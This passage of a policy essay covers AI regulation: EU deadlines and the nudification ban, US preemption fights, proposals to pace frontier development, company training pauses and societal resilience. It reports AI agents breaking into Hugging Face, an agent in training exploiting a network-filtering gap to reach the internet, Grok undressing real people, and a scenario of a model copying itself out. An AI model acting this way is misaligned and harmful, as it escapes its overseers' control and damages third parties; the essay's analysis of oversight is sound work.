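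Expiry dates are meant to force legislators to reconsider a law. In 2021 the EU passed a temporary law that let messaging services scan for images of child sexual abuse. It was due to expire in August 2024, but legislators hadn't agreed on a permanent replacement, so they extended it to April 2026. When a law has an expiry date, legislators can extend it without deciding what should replace it, or let a protection lapse while they argue.

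### When soft law works

Soft law is the quickest kind of rule to change, but most soft-law programmes for AI have no public way to ensure that commitments are kept. The exceptions in Marchant's research tended to have credible indirect enforcement and a reputation for legitimacy. In his Carnegie Council article, he cites stem cell research, where leading journals publish only scientists who follow agreed standards. Courts can also hold a company liable for ignoring principles its industry has accepted, and insurers can refuse to cover it.

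Marchant acknowledges that AI is a harder case, because companies would have to follow guidelines that reduce their profits. A scientist who wants to publish has little choice but to follow the journals' standards, whereas an AI developer that ignores a voluntary limit may win customers, unless those customers or its insurer insist on the limit.

### The case for legal restraint

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026), a law professor at the University of Nebraska, argues that legislators should rarely write special laws for AI. He thinks courts can adapt general law, including negligence, contract, fraud and consumer protection law. These laws concern what people do to each other, whatever tool they use.

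One of his examples is defamation, as when ChatGPT wrongly said that an Australian mayor, Brian Hood, had been imprisoned for bribery. Defamation law has never required the defendant to have written the words personally, so a developer can be liable if a defective design caused the false statement, or if the developer learned of it and kept publishing it. For accidents with no obvious cause, courts can presume carelessness or hold a manufacturer liable without proof of fault. When drivers sued Toyota over sudden acceleration, a court let the litigation proceed even though an expert couldn't identify the exact software bug.

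Dickinson also argues that special statutes do harm, for four reasons:

- **Ignorance.** Legislators would need to know how a technology will develop and how millions of people weigh its risks and benefits. Nobody has that knowledge, so a statute turns a guess into an obligation.
- **Capture.** California's legislature hurried through a privacy law in 2018 to head off a stricter ballot proposal. Lobbyists helped soften it, and large companies could bear its costs more easily than small ones. Dickinson adds that the social network Bluesky stopped operating in Mississippi because of an age-verification law.
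- **Selective enforcement.** No agency can pursue every breach, so officials choose, and may choose their enemies or the cases that make headlines.
- **Ossification.** Agencies must complete so many analyses and prepare for so many lawsuits that they avoid updating their rules.

His main case study is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 against hackers. A 1996 amendment extended it to almost any computer connected to the internet. The Act punished anyone who "exceeds authorized access", and prosecutors read that to include breaking an employer's computer policy. The Supreme Court rejected this reading in 2021 by six votes to three, noting that it could make it a crime to embellish a dating profile.

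The case shows that a law can come to apply far beyond its purpose as technology changes, but it isn't good evidence for leaving matters to courts. The disputed words were broad and vague, and the Supreme Court took 25 years after the amendment to narrow them. General laws also leave officials plenty of discretion. An attorney general who can sue over any "unfair" business practice has at least as much as one enforcing a list of specific duties.

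California's suit against OpenAI supports Dickinson in one respect, since the state relied on old general laws where SB 53 was too narrow. But courts usually act after someone has been hurt and has sued. They can't consider a near miss inside a company if nobody outside knows about it, and damages can't undo a catastrophe. General law is a good backstop for harms that a victim can see and prove, but it is much weaker at revealing hidden dangers, which reporting and testing duties are meant to do.

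Dickinson doesn't oppose all new law. He accepts that technology sometimes requires it, and that California's privacy act meaningfully expanded users' rights.

### The EU postpones its high-risk rules

The EU had planned to apply its rules for standalone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from 2 August 2026. 高 reports that these rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and that those for AI inside regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, a delay of a year.

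The Commission proposed the change in November 2025, in a package of amendments known as the AI omnibus. Under its proposal, the rules would start some months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards and guidance were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Parliament and the member states made those dates fixed instead. This gave companies certainty and removed a reason for those that help write the standards to work slowly, but the rules can no longer start early if the standards are ready.

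The speed of technological change explains little of this delay, because employers and banks were using software to sort applicants and borrowers well before ChatGPT. The European standards bodies had missed their 2025 deadline, many member states hadn't organised their authorities, and industry lobbied for more time. Legislators could have applied the simpler duties on schedule and postponed only those that needed standards, so the breadth of the delay was a political choice.

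The episode supports Dickinson's warnings about detailed statutes and organised industry. It also shows a problem with his remedy, because companies can lobby against rules as effectively as they can lobby for rules that suit them. Discrimination law still protects job applicants in the meantime, but they often don't know that software screened them, as in New York City.

### From the Grok scandal to a ban

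In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly, and some showed children. On 9 January, X limited image generation on the site to paying users. Within a week, it said it had also blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. On 26 January, the European Commission opened an investigation under the existing Digital Services Act.

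Supporters of a ban could attach it to the omnibus, which was already before Parliament. Michael McNamara, the Irish member in charge of the bill, led the effort (Irish Legal News, *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*). Parliament backed the ban in March, negotiators reached a deal in May, and Parliament approved the rules in June (Bot Mutiny, *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect*, 2026). The ban took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Legislators needed about five months to agree on a text, and companies then had more than five months to prepare.

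The ban covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, or that generate child sexual abuse material. *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. But *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that a provider can stay on the market if its system has "adequate technical safeguards". Including this standard in the rule protects ordinary image generators that someone might misuse, but a regulator may have to argue about what is adequate.

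Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible from at least two EU countries on the ban's first day. He and the researcher Benjamin Shultz tested the sites with an AI-generated picture of a woman. Eight of the ten removed clothing, and six undressed her completely for free, according to Bot Mutiny. The only safeguard they found was a box users could tick to say they had consent. No plausible reading of "adequate" covers a tick box, so the vague wording didn't keep these sites online.

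Enforcement was the more obvious problem. Austria still hadn't named a responsible authority, according to a press release from the country's Green party (Grüne, 2026). Ireland's AI office was only five months old, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The Commission had sent Apple, Google and Meta formal questions about how they prevent the spread of these tools. That is a sensible start, because the Commission can reach those companies more easily than many of the sites.

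One day is too little time to judge a ban. The sites drew more than six million visits from the EU in October, which gives authorities a baseline. If visits stay near that level next summer, the ban will have failed in practice. If they fall sharply, authorities should still check whether users have moved to new sites or to open-weight models running on their own computers.

The older laws hadn't solved the problem either. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to sexual deepfakes. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in Parliament. The count includes members named on pages that merely advertise a deepfake tool. They found manipulated images still online for eight members, all women.

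Shultz and colleagues argue that the older laws failed because they act after the harm, rely on victims to find and report the images, and place their strongest duties on the largest platforms, while most of the images are on small sites. The EU also set no fixed deadline for removal, whereas new rules in the United States and Britain require it within 48 hours.

The ban lets an authority act against a tool before anyone is harmed, which is evidence against Dickinson's claim that general law is enough. But a special statute may not solve the problem either, because both kinds of law struggle against an offshore site with no assets in Europe.

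### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

State and federal legislators in the US introduced about 1,000 AI bills in the first four months of 2025, according to a count Dickinson cites. Most bills never become law, but developers reasonably worry about having to follow fifty sets of rules.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The ban exempted general laws that treat AI like anything else, so it would have come close to what Dickinson recommends. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1, and an attempt to add an override of state AI laws to that year's defence bill also failed. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. The White House asked Congress for a federal override in March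 2026.

An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Congress has not overridden the three state laws on frontier AI. SB 53 is still in force, and the New York and Illinois laws are due to follow in January. Because all three define a critical safety incident in the same way, frontier developers face less varied rules than one might expect from the number of bills. One federal law could be simpler for everyone, provided it replaced the state duties with duties at least as strong. If Congress overrode the state laws without creating federal duties, the public would have only general law to rely on.

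### How much of the delay was technical

| Delay | Length | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act proposal lacked rules for general-purpose models | From 2021 until the deal in December 2023 | Drafters didn't foresee the technology |
| Power to enforce those rules began after the duties | 12 months | Political choice |
| Code of practice missed its deadline | 10 weeks | Drafting and negotiation |
| High-risk rules postponed | 16 months and a year | Late standards, unready authorities and lobbying |
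| Scandal to approval of the sexual-image ban | About 5 months | Normal legislative work, speeded up by an existing bill |
| Approval of the ban to its start | More than 5 months | Political choice to give companies notice |

Technical change was clearly the main cause of only the first delay. It may have contributed to others, since standards are harder to write when the technology keeps changing. Six delays in one jurisdiction can't show what share of all legal delay is political, but they show that faster drafting would often have saved little time. The EU had months between approving the ban and applying it, enough time for every member state to name an authority and for each authority to prepare its first cases.

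## Slowing development and preparing for harm that rules miss

Governments can cope with AI in two ways that don't depend on writing rules faster. They can slow its development, which may itself require a law but would give legislators and safety researchers more time. They can also make society more resilient, so that AI does less damage when a rule is missing or unenforced.

### A letter asking for brakes

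On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026). By early August, 1,324 had signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026).

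The lab employees who signed the open letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that companies and governments must lay the groundwork early, because otherwise they will be unable to coordinate or will have to use much worse methods.

Employees turned to the government because their employers are stuck in what Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes as a prisoner's dilemma. Every developer might prefer that they all slow down, but one that slows down alone loses ground to the rest.

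### What Amodei wants written into law

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had been improving much faster since the summer because AI models were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, the Hugging Face break-in made him fear that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast, and he has a commercial interest in people believing that AI is powerful, but the same kind of failure had already happened on a small scale.

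On 30 November he outlined a law to deal with it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, names five elements, which Michael Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarises. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Developers would assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
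- Government agencies or licensed testers would test the models, and the government could block a release or an internal training run.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, as supervisors do in some banks.
- Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
- An agency would block models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

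In a second article, Parekh points out that the power to block training and the capability thresholds together nearly amount to a licensing requirement for training. That would be a large change, because the EU lets developers release models without prior approval and the American state laws rely mostly on disclosure.

Amodei rejects a general pause. He thinks it is infeasible, would give up great benefits, and could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

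The waiting period is less drastic than it sounds. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Suppose a new model would take researchers 240 days to build alone, and the newest AI doubles their speed, so that they finish in 120. If they have to work without it for the first w days, they finish in

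120 + w/2 days

A 60-day wait would extend the work to 150 days (25% longer), and a 90-day wait would extend it to 165 days (38% longer). The real delay would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

A waiting period is also easier to administer than a capability threshold, which depends on tests that go out of date. But someone still has to decide whether a new model is "much more capable" than the last.

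### What OpenAI and Anthropic have stopped so far

Both companies have recently halted some of their own work, which gives some evidence of what a developer can stop and for how long.

| Step | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, from November | The start of its next model's main training | At least six weeks |
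| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Using a new frontier model to build more capable ones | 14 days per model |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. Outsiders can't easily tell when the training pause began, though *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates it to July.

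The September pause came after an agent in a training environment found a gap in the network filtering and used it to reach a public chatbot on the internet. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it within another three, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI abandoned that training run, but ChatGPT and its paid services kept working throughout. The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

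OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access and can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). A regulator that wants the power to stop a training run could reasonably require every frontier developer to have the same cutoff mechanism.

So a large developer can stop training for a week or two without cutting off its customers. Nobody has yet shown that one could stop for six months while its competitors carried on. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. An outside authority could then assess that documentation, if the law gave it the job.

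Anthropic's delay is longer, and the company used it to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. But its 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone. The Straits Times attributes the difference partly to pressure from investors. In the example above, a 14-day wait would add seven days, or 6%. Amodei calls these steps experiments, so Anthropic could drop them.

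### Objections to slowing down

In June, Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a pause. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms and society, responded by telling Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and that Elon Musk would never agree to one. "Zero" was too strong, since OpenAI has paused twice and Musk has welcomed Amodei's September proposal, though welcoming it did not commit him to slowing down.

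David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026). This suspicion is reasonable because a market leader may gain from rules that its challengers struggle to meet. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, also distrusts the source of the proposals, but he wants more government involvement. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He notes elsewhere that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

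Parts of the plan are hard to explain as regulatory capture. It exempts companies well behind the frontier. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and says that obeying the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company that mainly wanted protection would ask for the opposite on both points. The greater danger is that, if the agency relies on Anthropic and OpenAI to tell it where to set the capability thresholds, it may set them where it suits those companies.

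The objection to slowing down with the most political force is competition with China. Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead. According to Parekh, Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. In the example above, a 90-day wait adds at most 45 days to each generation of models. If Chinese developers didn't wait at all, a six-month lead would disappear after four generations, or about 22 months, and a 12-month lead after eight. Losing the lead would be serious, but it wouldn't happen immediately. Amodei replies that the United States can slow China in other ways, mainly by tightening controls on chips, and can take reasonable precautions in the meantime. The two governments have also agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but they are far from agreeing on a limit that either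 could verify.

Competitors that agree to slow down could also break competition law, even if they mean well, because they would be agreeing to produce less. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

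Legislation would avoid most of this antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law haven't made a deal with one another. A company that pauses on its own also largely avoids it. The objection therefore applies mainly to joint promises, which are also the easiest kind to break.

Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a company has kept its promise to slow down. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Parekh observes that they named no enforcer and no waiting period. Downes (2026), in a commentary on it, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That judgment may be premature, because OpenAI promises concrete proposals on pacing soon in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

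The companies have started to let outsiders check some of their work. Anthropic agreed in October to an independent assessment by METR, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards. METR's figure on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's progress suggests that such access can produce facts that a regulator needs. But METR has no power to fine a company when it reports a broken promise. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up.

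A waiting period should be easier to check than most promises. An evaluator could compare the date a model finished training with records of who used it and for what. But Anthropic still allows safety and security work during its 14-day waiting period, and research on making a model more reliable can also make it more capable, so an evaluator would have to examine the work itself as well as its stated purpose.

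### The case for resilience

Slowing frontier AI development does not affect models that are already public. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience means that people and institutions can withstand an attack or failure and recover from it, whoever caused it.

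They take a position between those who expect superintelligence to remake society and those who defend the status quo. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on its capabilities. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this leads to superintelligence.

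If they are right, governments have more time than the speed of AI progress suggests. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system still has to test it, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. But the argument is much weaker for attackers. A criminal gang doesn't need a procurement process, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without waiting for any institution to adapt. Harmful uses may therefore spread faster than helpful ones, which strengthens their case for resilience but weakens their case for patience.

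### What it involves and who would pay

In cybersecurity, resilience means fixing flaws before attackers find them, limiting what an intruder can reach, and keeping backups that work. OpenAI argues in a policy paper that defenders have a temporary advantage because they can use advanced AI before attackers have equally good tools. It wants governments to require developers, hosting companies, businesses that use AI and their users each to secure the systems they control. It also calls for investment in maintenance and recovery, which it says have been underfunded for decades. OpenAI would profit if defenders bought more AI, but the underfunding is real. A small hospital can't easily pay for this work, and the volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software earn nothing from the companies that depend on it. Some of the money will have to come from governments or from the large companies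 that use the software.

Firms that make DNA to order are the first defense against biological attacks, because they can check customers and refuse dangerous sequences. If an attacker gets past these checks, authorities need to detect the outbreak early and have protective equipment and vaccine factories ready. If cases double every four days, detecting an outbreak 12 days sooner means responding to an eighth as many cases. Taxpayers would have to fund most of this, because hardly anyone will pay privately for a vaccine factory that may stand idle for twenty years.

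Fraud is the easiest of the three to pay for, because banks can prevent it and bear the cost. They can delay unusual transfers, confirm the recipient's name and freeze stolen money, as some already do at the FBI's request. Since October 2024, Britain has required banks and other payment firms to refund most people tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving firms splitting the cost. This gives them a reason to stop fraudulent payments, whether or not the scammer used AI to clone a voice.

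### Why companies prepare too little for a shared emergency

A developer can pay for its own security, but some emergencies require several organisations to act together. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and include little about how developers would respond with others if prevention failed. Many of those policies have clear internal triggers, such as a test result that requires stronger safeguards, but a cloud company or a power grid operator couldn't learn from them what the developer would do next.

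Developers have a financial reason not to fund shared emergency preparation. Suppose a joint emergency team costs $10 million a year and prevents $100 million of expected damage, of which any one developer would suffer $5 million. No developer would fund the team alone. Ten developers could each pay $1 million and all benefit, but each would benefit more if the other nine paid. Mengesha adds that companies like to keep their plans vague because a published commitment weakens their position with regulators and competitors.

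Uncertainty makes cooperation harder. In experiments on climate change that Mengesha cites, players had to together contribute enough money to avoid a catastrophe. When they didn't know exactly how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even though they understood the stakes. AI developers know even less about where the danger lies.

Mengesha proposes a public register of emergency plans. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model copying itself out of a developer's systems. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan covering what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority running the register would check the plans for gaps and conflicts. A company might also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act as promised.

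The proposal is untested, and Mengesha acknowledges that organisations might file impressive plans they couldn't carry out. Regular exercises would expose some of these plans. A basic version would be cheap, since it needs only scenarios, willing participants and someone to review the plans. The Hugging Face break-in would make a good first scenario, because Hugging Face had already stopped the attack by the time it spoke with OpenAI.

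### The patching rush of autumn 2026

Defence can itself cause damage. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies said they had no evidence that a cyberattack was responsible or that the outages were connected.

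AI may have contributed indirectly to the outages. Organisations were hurrying to patch flaws that AI had found, and rushed patches can break the systems they are meant to protect. The US director of national intelligence blamed such patching for the National Security Agency's outage. Nobody has shown that such patching caused the other outages, and Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI.

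Even careful patching will cause some failures if there is enough of it. If one fix in a thousand breaks something, an organisation that makes 100 fixes a year can expect a failure every ten years. An organisation that makes 18,000 fixes, the number of security issues Anthropic reported fixing, can expect 18 failures. An organisation can reduce the damage by trying each patch on a few machines first and keeping a quick way to undo it. But the remaining machines stay vulnerable during the trial, and attackers can study a published patch to find the flaw it repairs. Agencies that press companies to patch faster should count the resulting outages as well as the flaws fixed.

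### Which harms a prepared society can absorb

Resilience works best against harms that are limited and repairable. A bank can refund a fraud victim, and a company with good backups can recover from a break-in. Defenders can also use what they learn from each incident against the next one.

Relying on recovery works much less well when many incidents happen at once. If a country has enough specialists to restore the computers of ten hospitals a week, recovering from an attack on 500 would take nearly a year. A shortage of skilled people has limited human attackers, and AI agents could remove that limit. Governments should therefore measure how much damage they could repair at the same time, because a good record with separate incidents doesn't show this.

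Some harms can't be undone, however well a country prepares. Early detection and vaccines can reduce deaths from an engineered pandemic, but some people will die before the response works. Backups are little help against an AI system that copies itself to new computers faster than anyone can remove it. Even with preparation, governments have to stop most attempts to cause harms like these before they begin. Slowing development is more valuable for such harms because it gives governments time to learn how to stop them.
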